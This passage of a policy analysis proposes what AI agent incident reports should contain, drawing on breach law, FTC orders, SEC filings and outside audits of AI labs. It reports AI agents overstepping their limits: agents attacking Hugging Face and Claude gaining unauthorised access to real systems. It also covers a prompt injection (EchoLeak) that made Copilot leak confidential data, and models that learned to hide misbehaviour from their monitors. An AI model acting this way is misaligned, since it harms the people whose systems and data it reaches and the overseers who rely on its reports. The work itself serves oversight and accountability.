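Many of the lawyers blamed their reluctance on a court decision involving Capital One, an American bank. The bank confirmed in July 2019 that it had had a data breach. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to investigate such incidents. The bank hired a law firm, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same kind of work at the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm. The report later went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

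Customers suing the bank also asked for the report. In *In re Capital One* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia mainly considered whether Mandiant would have written much the same report if nobody had been likely to sue. The bank had to prove that Mandiant would not have, and failed, largely because its old and new agreements with Mandiant covered the same services. The judge ordered the bank to hand over the report.

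Capital One had argued that such a ruling would push companies to stop keeping a security firm on retainer, or to hire an unfamiliar one after each breach. The judge replied that companies could use separate agreements or separate teams instead. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, several lawyers did come to prefer unfamiliar firms, and others stopped asking for written reports. One lawyer said that about three quarters of cases had a written report before the ruling, and fewer than a quarter did afterward.

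A rule on AI agents that required companies to report the root cause only "if known" would give them the same reason not to find out. The rule should therefore require an investigation and a written explanation. But by the court's reasoning, a legally required report would probably not be protected in a lawsuit, because the company would have had to write it anyway. If legislators want candid reports, they may have to provide some protection themselves.

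### What an independent board found at Microsoft

Outside investigators can sometimes establish what a company will not put in writing. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts, to do this for major security incidents. Its founders modelled it loosely on the agency that investigates plane crashes. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to the Chinese government had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

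The hackers had forged login credentials with a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016. In September 2023 Microsoft publicly said the likely root cause was that the key had leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs to support this, TechTarget reported. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that its explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

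Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The board could still explain much of what went wrong. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but put it off. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts open government and business accounts as well. Microsoft also lacked security controls that other cloud companies had. A company that can't explain how an incident began can still report the weaknesses that made it so damaging.

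In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, describes Microsoft's decisions to give security a low priority as a root cause, a conclusion few companies would write about themselves.

The board could not compel anyone to cooperate, but Microsoft cooperated anyway. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the review with persuading Microsoft's chief executive to tell all staff to put security first. Greene helped create the board, so he is not a neutral judge, and he gives no figures on whether Microsoft's security improved.

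On 20 January 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The board was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies and never finished. Four senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025), but by September 2025 it still had no members. DiMolfetta reported in November on a proposal in Congress for a new board that would also cover AI (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

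Greene thinks a new board should have a limited power to compel cooperation. He also wants it clearly separate from the agencies that help victims during an attack, because some of the telephone companies feared that whatever they told those agencies would reach the board.

Even a well-designed board would investigate few incidents. The old board completed three reviews in its first three years. For most agent incidents, the companies' own reports will be the main evidence, so the form has to include some of the questions an investigator would ask.

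### Three kinds of cause in an agent incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to choose those questions. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. The paper divides the causes of AI agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The table applies these categories to the wholesaler whose agent paid $40,000 to a fraudster.

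| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example at the wholesaler | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | The software did not flag emails that asked for a change of bank details | Standing instructions, records of recent changes, logs from the connecting software |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | A false email, and access to both supplier records and the bank | The operator's instructions, the email, tool versions, permissions |
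| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly | The agent treated the email as a genuine request from the supplier | The agent's written reasoning and a timed record of its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" for flaws that an observer can see in what an agent writes or does, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind. They classify these flaws by the step in which they occur: observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

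Knowing which step failed helps the developer choose the repair. Suppose the fraudster's email came from an address one letter different from the supplier's. If the software gave the agent only the text of the email, the agent could not have noticed the difference, and the developer should change the software. If the agent received the address and ignored it, the developer may need to change the model's training or instructions.

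EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what investigators cannot learn without this data. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential information. Microsoft issued a fix after researchers reported the flaw. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software had failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and obeyed them anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

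The framework is a sensible checklist, but its value is unproven. Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators using it on the same incident would reach the same conclusion. They also acknowledge that its categories overlap. A badly chosen goal, for example, could count as a system factor or a contextual one.

### From trigger to root cause

An investigator can start from the harm and work backwards, in this case from the payment to the changed supplier record and then to the email that triggered the change.

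For each step, the investigator asks what made it possible and whether the loss would have happened without that condition. Here the loss depended on several conditions. The wholesaler would have kept its money if the email had never arrived, if the agent had checked the sender's address, if the agent had been unable to edit supplier records, or if the new account had required a person's approval.

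Ezell and colleagues give no rule for choosing among such conditions. A useful rule is to ask which change would also have prevented the loss if the trigger had been different. Blocking the fraudster's address would have stopped only that fraudster, while a check on every changed account would also have caught a forged letter, a message from a supplier's hacked mailbox, or a typing error. The missing check is therefore the root cause, and the other conditions are contributing factors. Some incidents will have more than one root cause, so the form should have room for several.

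The companies can sometimes test their explanation by replaying the incident with one thing changed. For this they need the same version of the model, the same settings and the same inputs. They also need many replays, because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose the agent makes the bad payment in 5 percent of replays. The chance of seeing no bad payment at all is then

in 20 replays: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

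in 100 replays: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent

A company that replayed the incident 20 times after a repair could easily conclude it had solved the problem when the repair had changed nothing. A report that relies on replays should therefore give their number and results.

### When the agent's explanation is unreliable

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. This reasoning is often the best clue to why an agent did something, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite OpenAI research in which models penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide their misbehaviour. Operators cannot know whether a developer has trained a model this way, so the developer should disclose it.

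Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrote, "The supplier has confirmed its new bank details." The report can quote this, but should not present it as the reason for the payment. To test whether it was the reason, the developer could replay the incident repeatedly without the sentence in the email that claimed to confirm the details. If the agent paid just as often, the email's claim probably made little difference.

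The form should ask what supports each claim about the cause. A log may show it directly, replays may support it, or the company may have inferred it from the agent's written reasoning. The wholesaler's report might read:

> The log shows that the agent changed the supplier's record at 7:02 p.m. and paid the new account at 7:04. In 100 replays with an approval step, it made no payment without approval. We do not know why it accepted the email as genuine.

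The last sentence is useful because other operators might otherwise assume that a better email filter would solve the problem. The report should also list the main explanations the company has ruled out or is still investigating.

A company that learns its explanation was wrong should have to correct it promptly, wherever it published the original. Microsoft left its inaccurate account uncorrected for six months. OpenAI and the outside investigators still disagree about why its agents attacked Hugging Face. When a disagreement like this remains, a report should give both explanations and the evidence for each.

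### What the operator should report

The table lists six items that would describe the operator's role. The answers are invented and assume that the fraudulent payment happened at about 7 p.m. on a Monday. The last column grades how well breach research supports each item.

| Item | What to state | The wholesaler's answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact text the agent received, and any recent changes | "Keep supplier records up to date and pay invoices when due" | Untested |
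| Permissions | Tools, accounts and spending limits, and whose login the agent used | Could edit supplier records and make payments, with no limit | Untested |
| Safeguards | Which were on, off or unavailable, who decided this, and whether they worked | The developer offered an approval step, but the finance manager never switched it on | Supported only through a route |
| Monitoring | Who checked the agent's work, how often, and any earlier warnings | Nobody read the payment log | Untested |
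| Time to notice | From the first harmful action to its discovery, and who discovered it | 2 days and 20 hours, by the supplier | Untested |
| Time to stop | From discovery until the agent could no longer repeat the harm | 40 minutes | Untested |

The operator should give the agent's exact instructions because a summary can omit the important part. "We told the agent to manage supplier payments" sounds harmless, but the operator may also have told it never to delay a payment. OpenAI left the instructions out of its report on the Hugging Face attack.

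An operator should also have to disclose safeguards that it switched off on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did. The operator may have had a good reason. For example, a company might turn off an approval step because it produced hundreds of pointless requests a day, in which case the developer needs to improve that step.

Delays in noticing harm and delays in stopping the agent point to different problems. An operator that takes three days to notice a bad payment needs better monitoring, while one that notices at once but takes three days to stop the agent may have nobody on duty with the authority or the password to do so. Reports should measure the time taken to stop the agent from when any employee or automated alert first identifies the harm, not from when senior managers accept that it is serious. Otherwise a company could make its response look faster by being slow to tell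 those managers.

### What only the developer knows

The wholesaler can fill in every row of that table, but it can't say how the model was trained or whether the same thing has happened to other customers. The developer should report the exact version of the model and its software, what changed since the previous version, the default settings, and any similar failures it knows about.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what companies should keep for investigators. The report would include the version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings, and a description of each tool and what it let the agent do, and could include logs with private details removed. Companies would keep the complete logs, training details and records of changes, and hand them over only if an investigator asked.

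The developer and the operator should each complete their own part of the form, with a shared reference number linking the two parts. Neither should have to guess about the other's part. An operator should be able to answer "only the developer knows this", and the regulator can then ask the developer.

Who has the records can depend on where the agent runs. If it uses a browser that the developer runs, the developer may have a record of every page. If it works on the operator's own computer, only the operator may know which accounts were open. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for such details after an incident, as ordinary software often does after a crash. Operators also depend on what developers let them see. The US State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion before Microsoft did, with the help of a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

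The records may also be gone before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Companies in Bisogni's study took almost four months on average to notice a breach. If operators took as long to notice an agent incident, the developer would often have deleted the evidence. Some customers had agreements under which the developer normally kept nothing.

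Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. As soon as an operator discovers an incident, it should ask the agent's developer to preserve the logs. The form could record the date of that request, which would show whether the operator asked too late or the developer deleted the logs despite the request.

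### How far breach research supports these items

None of the breach studies covered so far compared companies that had to disclose a root cause with similar companies that did not. California's standard notice comes closest to allowing that comparison, but nobody can isolate the effect of its heading about the cause. Schwarcz and colleagues show that companies avoid documenting causes, but they did not measure whether better documentation leads to fewer breaches.

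The evidence on breach notification therefore supports including root cause in incident reports only indirectly, through the finding that identity theft fell where companies had to report breaches to a regulator. This support is weak because those regulators may never have learned what caused the breaches.

The support for reporting safeguards is even weaker, because it rests on the result for stolen encryption keys, and Kesari disagrees with Sullivan and Maniff about that result.

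The value of reporting the trigger, contributing factors, evidence for each claim and model version is untested, as is the value of reporting the operator's instructions, permissions, monitoring and response times. The better reason to include them is that the outside investigators needed most of this information to explain the Hugging Face attack, and an operator can supply its part with little effort. Their possible usefulness to a regulator is a weaker reason, because it would justify almost any question on a form.

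### Objections to reporting causes and roles

Companies may object that an incident report would give plaintiffs evidence against them. The interviews suggest that companies do fear this, even though most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect a company's internal investigation from use in lawsuits, even if the company shared it with regulators or insurers. In return, the company would have to disclose a standard set of facts that anyone could use against it.

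For AI agents, the facts open to use in court could include the operator's instructions and permissions, the safeguards, and the times of events. The analysis of why the agent acted as it did, and the recommendations, could go to the regulator but be protected from use in court. But injured people would lose access to some of the most useful evidence, and companies would try to move awkward facts into the protected part. Legislators would need to define the factual items precisely. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a partial model. It requires companies to describe the weaknesses that attackers exploited and the defences that were in place, and provides that reporting does not waive legal privilege.

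Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold training methods and software code than the operator's role. A wholesaler reveals little of commercial value by admitting that its agent had no spending limit. If the cause is in a developer's secret code, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access to it, for example at the developer's offices. The report could then describe the fault without including the code.

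Protecting users' privacy is harder, because an agent's logs may contain everything its users typed and every document it read. A clinic whose agent emailed a medical history to a stranger should report what kind of information the agent sent and which permission allowed it, but not the history itself. Removing names from a report is fairly easy, but keeping complete logs for longer creates a larger risk because a thief could steal them. That is a good reason to limit how long operators keep logs, and to extend the limit only for risky uses or after an incident.

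A detailed account of a weakness could also help attackers, especially if the developer needs months to retrain the model. The regulator could first give operators the details and a temporary precaution, such as cutting off the agent's access to email, and publish the full account after the repair. But there should be a deadline for publishing it. The public notices about EchoLeak left out sensitive details, which may have been prudent, but outsiders then couldn't check the repair.

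The most serious objection to the operator items is that developers could use them to shift blame to operators. A developer could truthfully report that the wholesaler never switched on the approval step, even if the developer had left it off by default and put the setting three menus deep. The developer should therefore have to report the default setting, any warning it gave, and how many other operators used the same configuration. If 4,000 of 5,000 operators had left the approval step off, the wholesaler's choice would look more like a predictable result of the design than carelessness.

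## Remediation and commitments that outsiders can check

After the wholesaler explains why its agent paid a fraudster $40,000, its suppliers will want to know what it has fixed and whether they can rely on its promises.

### Four kinds of repair

A company that says it has "resolved the issue" may have switched the agent off, repaid the victims, corrected the fault or warned other users. It can do one of these without the others, so a report should describe each separately.

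| Repair | What to state | The wholesaler's answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the harm | How and when the company stopped it | Cut off the agent's access to the bank 40 minutes after the supplier complained | Untested |
| Restoring those affected | Who lost what, and what they have got back | Paid the supplier in full, four days late | Supported only through a route |
| Fixing the cause | What changed, and how the company tested it | Added an approval step for changed accounts, not yet tested | Supported only through a route |
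| Preventing recurrence elsewhere | Where else the weakness exists, and whom the company has warned | The developer warned the 4,000 operators that had left the approval step off | Supported only through a route |

The evidence is weak in every case. In experiments, compensation and corrective action did more than an apology to keep customers. Investors seem to reward companies for describing their precautions. The evidence that companies learn from each other's breaches comes from a few security officers' accounts of their own work.

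To prevent an incident from recurring elsewhere, a company has to find out where else it has happened, and its search can easily miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth, which staff found only because they came across an overlooked set of transcripts while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious. A report should therefore state where the company searched and how. The case is also mild evidence for outside checks, since preparing for one exposed the gap before METR had examined those transcripts.

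### When the repair does harm

*Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) followed 3,025 American hospitals from 2012 to 2016. In the three years after a breach, patients with a suspected heart attack waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, which guidelines recommend within ten minutes of arrival. Deaths within 30 days rose by up to 36 per 10,000 heart attack patients.

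Choi and his co-authors suspect that new security measures, such as stricter logins, slowed doctors and nurses. But they did not observe which measures each hospital adopted, so disruption from the breach itself or a tighter budget could also be responsible. A delay of less than three minutes seems too short to explain that many deaths unless other steps in patients' care slowed too.

A company should have to consider what its repair might break. Suppose a clinic's agent emails a medical history to a stranger. If the clinic then cuts off the agent's email, patients may stop receiving their test results. The report should name the main risk of the repair and explain how the company will watch for it, though this requirement is untested.

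Repairs made under pressure may also achieve less. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals had fewer security failures if they invested before a failure rather than after one. Outside pressure reduced the benefit of investing early. Perhaps hospitals that have to satisfy a regulator buy what the regulator will recognise rather than what they need.

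### Promises made under Federal Trade Commission orders

When the FTC accuses a company of careless security, the company usually settles by accepting an order. A typical order lasts 20 years and requires a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

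ChoicePoint, the data seller that had let criminals obtain credit reports, accepted such an order in 2006. In 2008 it turned off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months. During that time an intruder searched the database for 30 days and exposed the data of 13,750 people. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had violated the order. In 2009 the company paid $275,000 and agreed to report on the database's security every two months for two years.

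The original order did not call for checks often enough to catch this. If an assessor had looked at the tool on one random day in a two-year period, the chance of finding it off would have been

4 months ÷ 24 months ≈ 17 percent

A check every two months would have caught it.

Facebook's 2012 order also required outside assessments. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. The $5 billion penalty in 2019 settled a claim that Facebook had broken the order.

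Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, argued that the privacy assessments required under FTC orders fell well short of audits. Assessors often relied on what the company's managers told them instead of testing the controls themselves. The company chose and paid the assessor, and the public saw only a redacted version of the assessment.

An order can also be too vague to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, for this reason. The order required a "reasonably designed" security programme but did not specify what the company had to do, so a judge could not have decided whether LabMD had obeyed it.

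The FTC then rewrote its standard order. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who ran its consumer protection bureau, explained that new orders named particular safeguards, such as encryption and access controls. Assessors had to identify the evidence for each conclusion and could not withhold their documents from the FTC. The FTC would approve the choice of assessor every two years, and a senior executive had to certify each year that the company was complying.

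These changes address the main criticisms, but no study seems to have compared breaches at companies under the old and new orders. The cases show how promises can fail, but not how often, because an order that worked would not have made the news.

### The parts of a verifiable commitment

Suppose the wholesaler's first draft promises only to "strengthen our payment controls". The table shows how to reword this promise so that an outsider could tell whether the company had kept it.

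| Part | The wholesaler's commitment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A person will phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before any payment to a changed account | Untested |
| Responsible person | The finance director | Untested |
| Date | In force from 1 March, with results published by 15 May | Untested |
| Measure | The control stops all 30 false invoices in an April test, and genuine payments take no more than one extra working day | Untested |
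| Evidence | The test results, the call records and the payment log | Untested |
| Checker | An outside accountant, who chooses the test dates and may publish the result without the company's consent | Untested |
| Consequence of failure | The agent loses access to the bank until the control passes a new test, and the company informs the regulator within five days | Supported only through a route |

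The last row gets a higher grade because both studies of individual provisions found less identity theft where people could sue over violations. That is evidence that consequences matter in general, though breaking a notification law differs from breaking a promise to repair something. The FTC cases give good reasons to include the other parts, but nobody compared orders with and without a given part.

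The number of test invoices matters, as the number of replays did. A control that let through one false invoice in ten would pass a test of ten invoices about 35 percent of the time, but a test of 30 only about 4 percent.

The limit of one working day is there because of the hospitals. Without it, the company could pass the test by blocking nearly every payment.

The public report can identify the person responsible for a commitment by job title alone, as long as the regulator knows who holds the job. Naming someone is meant to ensure that the person responsible has the authority and budget to keep the commitment, and a junior employee with neither would be easy to blame.

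### How AI companies' promises compare

OpenAI's most precise promise is to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *Control Room* describes the system that does this. The page accompanies *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of OpenAI's safeguards published on 18 November 2026. The system covers research work, including training and testing, and OpenAI built it to stop output if it goes down.

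The action and the measure are clear, and the promise needs no future date because the system already exists. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, so a faster switch would have made no difference in June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the ExploitGym test continue.

OpenAI has a second rule that partly covers this gap. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The longest delay that the two rules allow is then

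30 × 60 + 35 = 1,835 seconds

The 35 seconds are only 2 percent of that. Staff could also wrongly dismiss the alert as false, and the agent would carry on. An outsider could test the whole process by triggering realistic alerts without warning and publishing how long each halt took and how many alerts staff dismissed. The tasks announced for OpenAI's outside assessors do not seem to include timing a halt.

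Some of OpenAI's other statements are too vague for outsiders to show that OpenAI has broken them. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". That is an honest description of an ambition, but it sets no standard that outsiders could check.

A promise with severe consequences can also be hard to enforce. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have passed that level. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level.

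The voluntary White House accord has the opposite problem, because it sets clear dates but little else. Six companies signed it on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In December they agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

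Outsiders will easily be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no date to finish by, and the list of deadlines sets no terms for what the auditor can see or publish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by paying for a very narrow review. One remedy would be for each company to state the depth of the audit in advance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an AI auditing institute, that defines four levels of assurance for this purpose.

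### What outside assessors can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders into their offices, on quite different terms. The table compares four assessments, two of which had not reported by early December 2026.

| Assessment | What the assessor can see | What it can publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Only the internal version of the report | The review, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Any part (it removed nothing) |
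| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Any non-public information (it removed most of the key evidence) |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected safety tests and many transcripts, over six weeks | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
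| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Even the narrowest access in the table was useful. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An operator and its checker could similarly disagree about whether incidents stopped because a repair worked or because nobody had attacked the agent again. The checker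 should therefore publish its reasons as well as whether the operator passed.

METR's longer assessment shows how redaction can keep readers from checking a report's argument. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October without payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers still have to take most of the argument on trust.

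Readers at least know that something is missing, because METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several companies, mentioned redactions only if METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. An incident report should mark every redaction and give a reason, so that readers do not have to rely on someone else's judgment about which ones matter.

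The same assessment also shows why a measure should be a number, not just a pass or fail. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less confidence, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company this close to a limit should have to publish its estimate and the margin of error.

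OpenAI's arrangements with evaluators illustrate the problem with undefined promises. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers told NPR that the pilot announced in November fell short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale group pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

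Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This condition is worth copying because refusals are informative.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it could also suppress the most useful evidence about an incident, such as an engineer's recollection that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which limits the damage.

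Somebody should see the complete version of a redacted report. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has real influence. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports, from court testimony, that it has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the same paper expresses doubt that the foundation oversees the company independently enough. A regulator would be a better recipient for a mandatory incident report.

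The length of an assessment also matters. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous assessors would be far more likely to notice that someone had switched off a safeguard than assessors who made a single six-week visit or followed the FTC's two-year cycle.

None of this would suit a small operator like the wholesaler, which cannot host a research team and does not need one. An accountant could test its main promise in a few days by sending it false invoices. Only the agent's developer, whose product thousands of companies use, should have to pay for deeper scrutiny.

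### Objections to firm commitments

If a company has to keep its promises, its lawyers will prefer cautious wording. They may replace "will stop" with "will seek to reduce", or advise the company to promise nothing. The form can make this visible by including a field for each root cause, where the company must enter at least one commitment or explain why there is none. "We cannot fix this until the developer releases a new version" is a good answer, and more useful to other operators than a confident promise.

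It is harder to stop companies from setting easy targets. The wholesaler could promise to train all its staff by June, keep the promise and still have an agent that pays fraudsters. Companies should therefore state the root cause each commitment addresses and choose a measure that tests whether the same failure can still happen. Regulators can't rely on companies to set themselves difficult tests, so they will need to reject some proposals. Outside recommendations help because readers can compare them with the company's own list. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of an open model, OpenAI published which recommendations it had applied and why (METR, 2025).

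Companies that make dated, measurable promises risk litigation, because such promises are easy to use against them in court. Vague wording does not fully protect them, since the FTC already sues companies for deceiving customers about their security. LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection, paid $100 million in 2015 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier order, partly by failing to maintain a proper security programme.

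If every missed date led to a lawsuit, companies would promise as little as possible. A rule could let a company change a commitment before the deadline if it publishes the original wording, the new wording and the reason. The regulator should give a company that misses a target after an honest attempt a new deadline and another test, and penalize companies that hide a failure or falsify the evidence. Extensions would weaken the incentive to finish on time, so the regulator should be able to refuse a second one. Researchers have not compared strict and lenient versions of such a rule, so how lenient to be is a matter of judgment.

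## Who should receive the report and when, with a worked example

An incident report that covers the cause, the operator's role, the repairs and the commitments will run to several pages. If an agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier needs only a few lines of that report, but needs them before anyone has established the cause.

### Four documents for four kinds of reader

A document written for one kind of reader tends to leave out what others need. Listed American companies, for example, must describe their main risks to investors in their annual reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents from public databases. In half of the incidents, the company involved mentioned that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The same was true of 42 percent of fraud incidents, such as deepfake scam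 advertisements on Facebook. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

These companies may not have broken the law, because they have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and victims bear most of the loss from a scam advertisement. The count was also generous, because a general warning about the type of risk was enough for a match.

An AI agent incident should therefore produce four documents, each tied to one of the routes by which disclosure can reduce harm.

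| Document | Readers | How it could reduce harm | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | The people and companies affected | They protect themselves | Tested directly |
| Full report | A regulator | It investigates, asks questions and warns others | Tested directly |
| Technical summary | Other developers and operators | They fix the same weakness | Supported only through a route |
| Public record | Customers, investors, journalists and researchers | Companies take more care because they fear publicity | Supported only through a route |

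The tests in the last column compared breach laws that required a notice or a report to a regulator with laws that did not. Nobody has tested whether four documents work better than one. Mining also provides some evidence for the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

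The company should write only the notice and the full report. The regulator can extract the technical summary and the public record from these, which saves the company work and makes it harder for the company to give readers conflicting accounts. The operator and the developer would still need different forms. The American system for reporting problems with medicines, which Wei and Heim describe, already has separate forms for different kinds of reporter.

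### What early filings to the SEC leave out

Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Companies must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The filing must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company, according to Kovrr's *Form 8-K Item 1.05*. That list does not include the root cause, the repairs or the harm to customers.

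Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded after a year that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05, the heading for material incidents. Seven stated a material impact in their first filing, two more did so in an amendment, and the other 17 did not.

Some companies may have filed before they knew the impact. Others probably reported minor incidents to be safe, as people already suspected when Debevoise (2024) reviewed the first 100 days of reporting. According to Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*, SEC staff wrote to companies to ask why they had used Item 1.05, and some conceded that they might have misread the rule.

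In May 2024 an SEC official advised companies to put voluntary reports under a general heading, Item 8.01, instead of Item 1.05. A company that later decides the incident is material must then file again under Item 1.05, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The National Law Review counted 41 companies that had reported a new incident since April 2024, of which 26 used Item 8.01. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to search nearly 293,000 filings and found a similar share, with about two thirds of cyber incidents since the rule appearing outside Item 1.05. Anyone who counted only Item 1.05 reports would miss most incidents. AI agent incidents should all go on the same form, with a separate box for severity, so that the count does not depend on how serious the company thinks each one was.

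Companies often added information later. According to *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), 36 companies had made 54 filings under Item 1.05 by 12 November 2025, and 15 of them had filed more than once, though some of these may have had two separate incidents. The National Law Review found that amended filings often did not make clear when the company had discovered the new information. Later versions of an AI report should give the date each new fact was discovered, so that readers can tell whether a delay came from the investigation or the disclosure.

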